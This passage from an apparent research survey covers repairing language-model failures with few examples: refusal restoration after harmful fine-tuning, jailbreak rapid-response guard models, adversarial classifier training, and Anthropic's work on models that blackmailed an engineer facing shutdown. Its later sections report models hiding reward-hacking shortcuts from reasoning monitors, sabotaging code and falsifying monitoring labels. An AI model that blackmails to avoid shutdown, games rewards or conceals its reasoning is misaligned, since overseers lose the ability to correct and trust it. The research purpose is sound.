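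Zhang and colleagues tested for side effects by fine-tuning models on a useful task mixed with 100 harmful examples, then comparing the task scores before and after the repair. Llama 3.1's score for writing database queries went from 97.3 to 97.1, and its score on school mathematics stayed at 84.7. In a similar experiment with the older Llama 2 7B, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 45.78 to 45.76, and the repair took about a minute of computing. But database queries and school mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the repair makes models refuse harmless requests that do.

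Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and its attack success rate fell from 96.4 percent to 0. They used ten examples rather than one because the service requires at least ten.

In one published answer to a question about making explosives, the repaired Llama began with "Sorry" and ended by telling the user to follow safety guidelines, almost as in the training example. It also named what the user had asked for, so it was not just reciting the example. It seems to have learned a refusal template along with the general habit of refusing.

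### How they chose the example

The refusal about security checks was not one that happened to come up. Zhang and colleagues collected 256 candidates in 11 categories of harm and picked the best by optimisation. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{original}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{repaired}}\right) + \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{damaged}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{repaired}}\right)$$

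Here π stands for the probabilities a model gives to possible answers to a request x, and D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first part is small when the repaired model's probabilities on harmful requests are close to the original model's. The second is small when its probabilities on ordinary requests are close to the fine-tuned model's.

This search needs a copy of the model from before the damage. After a real incident there may be no such copy, because the fault may have been present from the start.

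The choice of example also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama 2 until it answered 95.2 percent of the harmful requests, then trained it on different refusals, one at a time. Three general refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to cause damage, lowered the attack success rate to 0, 0 and 0.3 percent. Refusals from the 11 specific categories lowered it to between 0.6 percent (illegal activity) and 16.4 percent (malware), with a median of 5.8 percent. Even the single malware refusal stopped most of the harmful answers in a test covering many subjects. But real incidents tend to be specific, so a company that trained its chatbot to refuse a malware request it had just answered might, on these figures, be left with a model that still answers about one harmful request in six.

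### Why ten steps can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the repair by the shape of the gradient. The parameters of one layer of a network form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term is one direction in which the layer can change, and σᵢ is its size. The share of the gradient that the first k directions account for is

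$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

A layer has thousands of directions, but for refusals the first 20 account for 86 percent of the gradient in Llama 2 and 92 to 95 percent in the other open models. Zhang and colleagues restored the refusals with a correction built from only 20 directions.

Part of this is expected, because the gradient from one text contains at most one direction per token (a word or piece of a word), so a short text can't produce many directions, whatever it is about. In a separate, more informative measurement, the main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the average of the whole candidate set by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals push the parameters in nearly the same directions, so one can substitute for many. *LSSF* (2026) describes a different repair that also relies on a small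 set of safety directions.

Zhang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that the number of training steps needed is at most proportional to

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log\frac{L_0 - L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

where r is the effective number of directions, ℓ and μ describe how the loss curves, L₀ is the starting loss, L* the lowest possible loss and ε the acceptable gap. The number of parameters doesn't appear. In line with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten epochs. But the loss in the proof is the loss on the refusals used for training. The proof therefore explains how a big model can learn one refusal quickly, but not why it then refuses other requests.

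### Reawakening and teaching

All the models in these experiments had refused most harmful requests before they were damaged, so the results show that one example can restore a disposition a model has already learned. Many incidents call for teaching a new disposition, and the results don't show that one example can do that.

Suppose a chatbot recommends an adult dose of a medicine to someone who mentioned, three messages earlier, that the patient is six years old. Training it on a refusal might bring out a general caution it already has, and it would then decline questions about medicines. It should instead learn to check the dose against everything the user has said about the patient. One example might be enough if the chatbot already does this in other settings, but nobody can tell from the incident alone whether it does.

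The table contains some evidence for the reawakening view. The repaired models rank in the same order as the originals, with Llama safest and Mistral least safe. Zhang and colleagues repeated the repair with seven different refusals, and Mistral always ended between 14.1 and 19.6 percent and Qwen between 9.8 and 11.7. If the models were learning refusal from scratch, we would have little reason to expect each one to return to roughly its old level. Mistral ended somewhat below its original 23.6 percent, so the example also slightly strengthened its disposition to refuse.

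In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the internal state of a language model and found more direct evidence that fine-tuning can override refusal without erasing it. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, after which it answered none of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instructions, and it answered 85.7 percent of the harmful requests. In a version with more safety training, they measured after each layer how strongly the network's internal state favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher.

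Two more results from Guo and colleagues fit this account. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0 after those 100 harmless instructions, and 50 did the same after 5,000 harmless instructions. Making every answer begin with an apology lowered the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without changing the model's parameters. The apology result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has begun an apology would tend to continue with a refusal even if this account were wrong.

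Researchers can also leave a network's parameters unchanged and add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal state while it runs. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised such vectors on a single example and found that the vectors changed safety-related behaviour on other inputs too. Since the network stays the same, the vector must be acting on something the network can already do. Microsoft reported in 2026 that training on a single prompt can also weaken a model's safety across many kinds of harmful request.

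Reawakening may be less reliable than the first results suggest. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) retested the one-refusal repair. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe answers after the repair was 100 percent when the damage came from 100 harmful examples, 67 percent with 500 and 13 percent with 1,000. Without the repair, the shares were 18, 10 and 11 percent. On the newer Qwen 3.5 9B, the shares after the repair were only 36, 53 and 2 percent. This contradicts the finding that the amount of damage hardly matters.

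The new test also calls for caution. The three sets of harmful examples came from different sources, so their content may matter as much as their number. Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which scored 100 percent in all six cases. It prepares a correction in advance, using thousands of examples and many stages of simulated damage. Still, a repair that works completely in one laboratory and mostly fails in another is hard to rely on after an incident.

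A similar dispute concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers suppressed the problem, even when they came from a different subject, but warns against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix all misbehaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly damaged and repaired models, and found that most of the rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. If the good examples are shorter than the bad ones, a model may largely be learning to write short answers. Refusals are usually short, so the refusal experiments could show some of the same effect.

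### One mathematics problem, a million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, on a single problem. Training on the best problem they report raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

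Unlike in the refusal experiments, the model here learns from its own attempts at one problem rather than by imitating a recorded answer. At every step it writes 1,024 answers to the problem, a program compares each with the answer key, and training makes the correct ones more likely. After 1,400 steps the model has made about 1.4 million attempts. A model can practice on an incident at this scale only if someone builds a way to score new attempts at handling it, such as a simulator.

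Much of the gain also has little to do with learning mathematics. One of the most effective problems is to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. Before training, the model already gave the right answer, 12.7 miles an hour, in 57.8 percent of its attempts. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong, but this made little difference. Training on this problem raised the MATH500 score to 72.8 percent. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for presenting an answer in the required format, right or wrong, it still made about four-fifths of the gain, reaching 65.4 percent.

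The rest looks like a real improvement in reasoning, and it transfers widely. Training on a single geometry problem improved the model's algebra and raised its score on a set of easy science questions from 48.0 to 55.8 percent. Scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps after the model had learned to solve the training problem. By the end, its working on that problem was gibberish in several languages with a correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to other problems remained readable.

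Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model", and their comparisons between models and problems support this. Llama 3.2 3B, which had much less mathematical training, gained only 5 points on MATH500 from the wind problem. Most problems raised the small Qwen model's score by about 30 points or more, but one that was too hard for it raised the score by 9. Training can't reinforce an answer the model never produces, so the method would help little after an incident in which the model never finds the right response.

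A wrong label can worsen the result of training. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer key for the wind problem to 4, which the model could learn to produce, the score reached only 57.0 percent. The score reached 64.4 percent when they used an absurd six-digit key that the model never matched. So a company that misjudges what its system should have done may do more harm if the system can easily learn the wrong lesson.

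*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports similar gains in physics, chemistry and biology from training on one well-chosen mathematics problem. A synthetic problem designed to combine skills from several subjects did better than any single natural one.

### New facts spill over

The best evidence that one example can teach a model something new comes from experiments with factual claims. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 1,320 short texts, many of them false or bizarre, such as one that associates joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on each text separately by including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, which otherwise contained ordinary training data. The models learned the texts, including claims that could not have appeared in their earlier training data.

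But the new facts also turned up where they didn't belong. After the text about joy, a model suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it with

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}\right]$$

where c runs over unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as other sentences about colours. A score of 10 means that the keyword has become ten times as likely on average. Priming also reached sentences on other themes, such as countries or jobs, but much more weakly.

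A clear pattern appeared after the model had seen a text only three times, 20 batches apart. Priming occurred when the model, before training, had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in its original text. Above that threshold, there was very little priming. The pattern held in three families of models. This is a problem for learning from incidents, which are often surprising, but engineers can measure the surprise before training and expect more priming from the most surprising examples.

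Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word. This cut priming by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2, a Google model, and by 50 percent in two other models. The other is to discard the largest 8 percent of the parameter changes. This cut priming in PaLM 2 by 96 percent while the model still retained the text, though the researchers could not explain why it works.

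However, the memory test checks only whether a model can complete text it has seen, which is closer to the test for recurrence than to the test for transfer. It doesn't measure whether the model is disposed to act on what it remembers. A model could remember that a child once stepped out from behind a white van, and mention white vans in conversations about parking, without ever advising a driver to slow down near one.

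So one example can teach a model a new association if training repeats it, and it can change behaviour broadly if the model has already learned the behaviour. None of these experiments tests whether one example can teach a new disposition. Such a test would train a model on one instance of a behaviour it has never learned, then check whether the behaviour carries over correctly to situations that look different. This would be hard to do well, because it is difficult to prove that a model trained on much of the internet has never learned something.

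### When refusals spread too far

Refusals generalise easily, which is a problem when they extend to harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of their correction on a Llama 2 model. Below 0.8 times the normal strength, the model still answered many harmful requests. Above 1.2 times, it began to refuse harmless ones, and its task score dropped quickly. Training on more refusals barely improved safety and made the models worse at their tasks.

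The number of refusals a model needs also depends on what else is in the training data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, mixed safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mix. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), the model's answers to harmful requests averaged 2.37 with no safety examples, 2.16 with 50, 1.48 with 150 and 0.57 with 1,000. With 150 examples, picking clear refusals from every category of harm instead of choosing at random lowered the average from 1.48 to 1.19. In the one-refusal repair, every step trains only on the refusal, whereas 50 safety examples among 20,000 instructions supply about one in 400 of the terms in the gradient.

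Engineers could therefore train on the incident separately, as the last step. But the repair would last only until the next round of fine-tuning, and Guo and colleagues undid much more safety training than that by fine-tuning on just 100 harmless instructions. Mixing in hundreds of refusals protects the model during fine-tuning, but Pham and colleagues found that too many make it reject innocent questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A single safety score can hide this problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) therefore measures excessive refusal and general ability separately from safety.

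## Experiments that turn one failure into many examples or into a principle

Training on a single example works best when the model can already produce the right behaviour. When it can't, engineers can write many variants of the failure to train on, or work out which principle the model failed to follow and teach that.

### Borrowing similar examples

Guard models, the separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs, traditionally need thousands of labelled examples for each safety rule, but a new slur or form of abuse comes with only a few. *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that starts with five examples and adds more from older data.

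Researchers trained PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, to classify text under four safety rules, and treated a fifth rule as the new problem. They picked five examples of the fifth rule at random, found the 100 most similar examples in the data for the other four, and trained on all 105. They adjusted only about 50,000 numbers placed in front of each input and left the model's own parameters unchanged. Adjusting all 62 billion parameters on so few examples worked less well.

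In one task, the model judged how acceptable an action was, and Balashankar and colleagues scored its judgements from 0 to 100 with a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. On the rule about degrading behaviour, the model scored 16.5 with no new examples and 18.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on the five new examples. Adding 100 random examples from the older rules raised the score to 19.6, while adding 100 similar ones raised it to 38.2. That is still a poor score, but the similarity of the added examples mattered far more than their number.

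The method borrows only from existing data, so there would be little to borrow for a failure unlike anything in that data. It improved results even for rules that overlapped little with the older ones, but all the rules concerned offensive or immoral conduct. Balashankar and colleagues did not try generating new examples, which they considered too resource-intensive for a classifier that needs frequent updates.

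### Writing a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, did generate them. They worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their most successful method goes as follows:

1. After a jailbreak has worked, a person or a program notices the harmful answer and saves the prompt. Peng and colleagues assume that this check is reliable but too slow to run before the user sees the answer.
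2. A language model reads the saved prompt and summarises the strategy behind it.
3. The same model writes new prompts that use this strategy to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues had it make 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak, spread evenly over different harmful subjects.
4. The engineers add harmless prompts, so that the guard model has to learn what separates the two kinds.
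5. They fine-tune the guard model on the mixture and set its threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless requests as before.

The most useful harmless prompts in step 4 would be look-alikes, which share a jailbreak's format and wording but contain an innocent request. They would help the guard model learn where the boundary lies, as the near misses did for Winston's arch program. Peng and colleagues used ordinary questions that people had sent to ChatGPT, which are easier to collect but less informative about the boundary.

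They tested the method on six types of jailbreak and three chatbots. After the guard model had trained on variants of one observed example per type, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new jailbreaks of the same types and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the guard model had never seen. The harmful subjects in the tests were also new. These are very large reductions from so little evidence, though the altered jailbreaks kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate as the unaltered ones.

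Peng and colleagues also compared generating variants with upweighting, by repeating the observed example until the training set was as large as the one with 1,000 variants per type. The attack success rate, averaged over the same types and the altered versions, was 12 percent with repetition and about 1.3 percent with variants. The training sets were the same size, so the ninefold difference comes from variety.

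The strength of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried generators from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40 percent, though some stronger generators did worse than weaker ones. They suggest that a generator's safety training may interfere with writing jailbreaks.

They also tried a defence that used a language model to write text patterns and blocked any prompt that matched one. With one example per attack type, the patterns worked well against recurrence, cutting the attack success rate on the same types more than 15-fold. They transferred much less well to altered versions, because a small change in wording is enough to avoid a match.

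The evidence on side effects is weaker. After fine-tuning, the guard model blocked almost no additional harmless questions, but the test questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have partly adapted to that collection. The collection's compilers had also removed inappropriate questions, which are the harmless questions most likely to resemble an attack.

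The method also works only after at least one attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could do great harm. The method would work better if attackers usually tried a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting a chatbot to swear, before using it for something dangerous. The minor success would then be a near miss, and the company could respond before the serious attempt.

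### Why variety helps

The arithmetic of gradients explains part of the benefit. Write the gradient from variant i as s + dᵢ, where s is the part that all the variants share, such as the strategy of the jailbreak, and dᵢ comes from that variant's own subject and wording. The average over n variants is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s+d_i) = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

If the incidental parts point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 variants, the average is about 3 percent of the size of a single incidental part, while s stays the same. If the program instead repeats one example 1,000 times, every dᵢ is identical and nothing cancels. In the van case, varying the coat, the vehicle and the light would remove most of the tendency to brake for white vans.

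Variants also change when generalisation happens. A language model can learn from a text through fine-tuning or in context, by having the text in its prompt. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) compared the two using invented facts that the models could not have met before. Given the same information, models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from text in their prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Adding inferences made in context to the training data improved fine-tuning.

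Peng and colleagues use a similar method. They put the jailbreak in a generator's prompt, and the generator summarises the jailbreak's strategy and applies it to new subjects. The guard model can then learn the strategy from a thousand examples instead of one. Fine-tuning the guard model on these variants worked better than placing the five most similar ones in its prompt.

All of this depends on an accurate summary. If the generator misidentifies what made the original work, it produces a thousand examples of the wrong thing. With a jailbreak, engineers can send the new prompts to the chatbot and see whether they still succeed. Many incidents can't be checked so quickly. For the chatbot that recommended the wrong dose, someone who knows about medicines has to decide which variants are dangerous and what the right answers would be.

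### When generated examples do harm

More variants are not always better. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state instead of its text. They imagined a company that has caught its model misbehaving a few times and has thousands of records of it behaving well. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples (examples of what the probe should detect).

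Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negative examples, which are very easy to collect, improved probes trained on only a few positives. They compared balanced training, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, to training on the same few positives with 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

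In most of these probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the examples so that the few positives counted as much in total as all the negatives. The probes could then learn from the negatives what ordinary behaviour looks like, without the negatives drowning out the positives as in the earlier arithmetic. The gain did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam that the probes caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent fell by 3 percentage points.

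Tyagi and Heimersheim then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Adding one generated email for each real one improved the five best probes about as much as adding a second real email would have. Performance fell when generated emails brought the total to ten or twenty times the number of real ones, especially when there were very few real ones. The probes had apparently begun to learn the generator's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim also read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to each other.

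Every dᵢ in the formula above includes the generator's style, so averaging doesn't remove it, however many variants there are. The generated emails most reduced the performance of probes that compared an email with the average spam email, while probes that used a small set of internal features kept improving even at twenty times.

A difference in method may explain why a thousand variants helped Peng and colleagues while ten or twenty times as many emails did harm here. Peng and colleagues spread their variants over many harmful subjects, which forced the variants to differ, whereas the spam generator was only instructed to be diverse. Their test may also have overstated the benefit. Its jailbreaks came from attack programs, some of which use language models, while its harmless questions came from people. A guard model that had partly learned to recognise machine-written text would have done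 well on that test, but harmless machine-written look-alikes would have exposed the problem.

### Teaching the reason

A classifier can learn to recognise variants of a jailbreak by the method they share. A fault of judgement is harder to recognise because it can appear in situations that look nothing alike.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes did extreme things in fictional tests. In one, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this behavior.

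They concluded that the cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations where Claude had no tools and could only reply. In an unfamiliar role, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its earliest training data, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

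Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on variants of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refrained. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these and measured its average rate of misbehavior on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

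| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with better reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The difference between 15 and 3 percent is striking because the AI does the right thing in both sets of transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues obtained the better reasons by instructing the model to weigh ethics and openness as it wrote its responses, then deleting the instruction before training. In the resulting transcripts, the AI more often explained why it would not sabotage a rival, instead of just carrying on with its work.

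But the good results from training on cases like the test did not extend to separate audits, which cover a broader range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training cases it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it hides a problem while leaving most of it in place, so a near-zero score on the blackmail test becomes weak evidence that the model behaves well elsewhere.

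The advice data in the last row of the table is quite different from the test. In this data, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Claude faces no such temptation and only helps the person think it through. Yet 3 million tokens of this data had the same effect as 85 million tokens of cases like the test, and the resulting model also did best in the audit.

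To write the advice, Claude drafted a dilemma based on one part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), revised the dilemma, wrote a reply, and rewrote the reply with that part of the constitution in view. Skipping the revision of the dilemma raised misbehaviour only to 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the rewrite of the reply raised it to 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the explanation.

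Kutasov and colleagues got a similar effect from texts that contained no chat transcripts. They generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, and trained a model on them before it had learned to act as a chatbot. With a large collection of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate was higher here because this model had received only light chat training. Many of the stories simply showed an AI handling a difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail.

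Variety also helped in a separate experiment, in which Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations and made the background instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the tests improved faster.

### What became of the original incident

In the most successful experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used the failure they had found to locate the gap in the safety training, and later to test whether the gap had closed, rather than training on it. A company with one recorded incident must also choose between training on it and testing with it, because an incident that has been used as training data is a poor test. Kutasov and colleagues do consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, but it is hard to tell from a single incident whether the fault is narrow.

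The chatbot that recommended the wrong dose might have a weakness with medicines, or it might lose track of what users said earlier in any subject. Engineers could test this with questions on unrelated subjects, such as a request for a recipe from a user who mentioned an allergy three messages earlier. If the chatbot fails those as well, training it on a thousand variants about medicines would leave much of the fault uncorrected.

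However, teaching a principle takes a lot of text. If the advice conversations were about as long as the transcripts of cases like the test, 3 million tokens would be about a thousand conversations. It also takes a person or model that can explain the principle well. Good reasoning was the scarce resource in these experiments, and one incident cannot supply it.

### How far principles carry

A principle learned early could wear off during later training. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues continued training several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning on safety tasks. The versions that had first trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. Google DeepMind reports related evidence in an informal research note. After the first phase of training, its researchers gave two Gemini models only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by demonstration. On most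 safety-related measures, their results were very close to those of the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

Both findings suggest that changing demonstrations and documents is a good way to intervene, but neither shows that a fix lasts through every kind of later training. Anthropic also had AI agents propose fixes for ten alignment failures, but did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

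A model might also learn to recite a principle without acting on it, a possibility that the experiments with bizarre facts left open. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so the documents changed behavior as well as memory. But the models, which were supposed to be Claude, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so some of what they had learned was apparently knowledge about Claude as a character.

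Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over to some very different tests, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are now old models. They could not say exactly why it worked, and they warned that their tests might miss other harmful behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four more case studies of models from several developers, including cases where models sabotaged code and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

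Explanations transfer better than examples of correct behaviour alone, at least in the one family of models where researchers have compared the two closely. Engineers still have to measure how far explanations transfer each time.

### Penalising what someone noticed

Variants and principles both give a model something to imitate. In reinforcement learning, engineers can also subtract points when they detect the failure, but any failures they miss go unpenalized.

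Google has described an accidental experiment of this kind. Current language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut by earning a high score without properly doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake.

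The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

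Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, so that every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning would then have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. An engineer who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen an improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably drove them down.

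A larger penalty would not have solved this. Let b be what a shortcut adds to the score, λ the penalty for mentioning it, and c whatever the model loses by keeping it out of its reasoning. Compared with doing the task honestly, the model gains

$$b-\lambda \ \text{ from an open shortcut}, \qquad b-c \ \text{ from a silent one}$$

Open shortcuts score worse than honest work once λ is larger than b. Silent shortcuts still score better than honest work whenever b is larger than c, regardless of λ. The value of c may be small for models that can solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

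Upweighting an incident in reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since it amounts to raising λ. If a company penalises a chatbot a thousand times as heavily for the one kind of lie that a reviewer caught, training favours both honesty and the kinds of lie that the reviewer would miss. To make honest work the better option, engineers have to lower b, for instance by repairing the task so that the shortcut no longer earns points. Teaching principles does not replace lowering b, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning shortcuts in training environments that reward them.

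Engineers can also look for silent shortcuts with a detector that isn't used in the penalty. A probe like those of Tyagi and Heimersheim could do this, because it reads the model's internal state and works even if the model never mentions the shortcut. But if the company then penalises whatever the probe flags, training will also favour shortcuts that the probe can't detect, and the company will need another detector to check for those.

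## Searching language models for failures before they happen

Penalties and detectors only work on failures that someone has thought to look for. Engineers use adversarial training to look for new ones before users run into them. In practice, it follows Christiano's loop, but with a limited search instead of an exhaustive one. A person or a trusted program has to check each apparent failure before the engineers train on it, because some will be borderline or not failures at all. After training, the engineers search again, because the model may have learned only to recognize the examples they already found.

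### Filtering injuries out of stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the first large test of this loop aimed at near-perfect reliability in a language model. The system reads three sentences of fan fiction and adds a fourth, which must not describe a new injury to anyone in the story. Injury stands in for catastrophe, partly because ordinary people can recognise it. One language model proposes sentences, and a smaller one, the classifier, scores each for how likely it is to contain a new injury. The system keeps drawing sentences until one scores low enough.

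The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. Three rounds of search followed. In the first, contractors wrote examples of injuries by hand and could submit one only if the classifier scored it below 0.05. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors rewrote existing examples with two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score, and the other listed plausible replacements for any word, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The three rounds added about 19,000 training examples, but other contractors found an injury in only about a third of them.

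Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set the same size after each round by replacing ordinary examples with new ones, so extra data could not explain any gain. They then measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find one more failure.

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

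The final classifier also caught most of the examples that contractors had used to fool earlier versions, while the examples that fooled the final version fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. So retraining had fixed some failures without introducing many new ones. But doubling the time needed to find a failure is a modest gain, and anyone willing to spend an hour could still get an injury past the filter.

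On ordinary stories, the search made no measurable difference. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that a very strict threshold had already cut the share of sentences with an injury from 2.4 percent to about 0.003 percent before any search. The filter also threw out about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this mattered little because the system could draw again, and raters liked the results almost as much as unfiltered ones. Among 2,447 injurious sentences in the final test, the first classifier missed two and the later ones missed three, two and two, so even a test set of 100,000 labelled sentences was too small to show whether the search had helped.

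The team had hoped for a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell. It later admitted that it had fallen well short of this goal and that its first public account had been too positive. One researcher got an unmistakably gruesome injury past the classifier with about 40 minutes of work.

The team had several explanations. Contractors were told to push the score as low as they could, which led them to borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. The classifier's adversarial training therefore included few blatant injuries. Contractors also reused tricks that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tools. The classifier was so small that it hadn't learned most of the examples from the search. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising its attackers' style,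 much as Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes learned the style of a text generator. The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since much of the execution could have been better.

### Training agents to ignore hidden instructions

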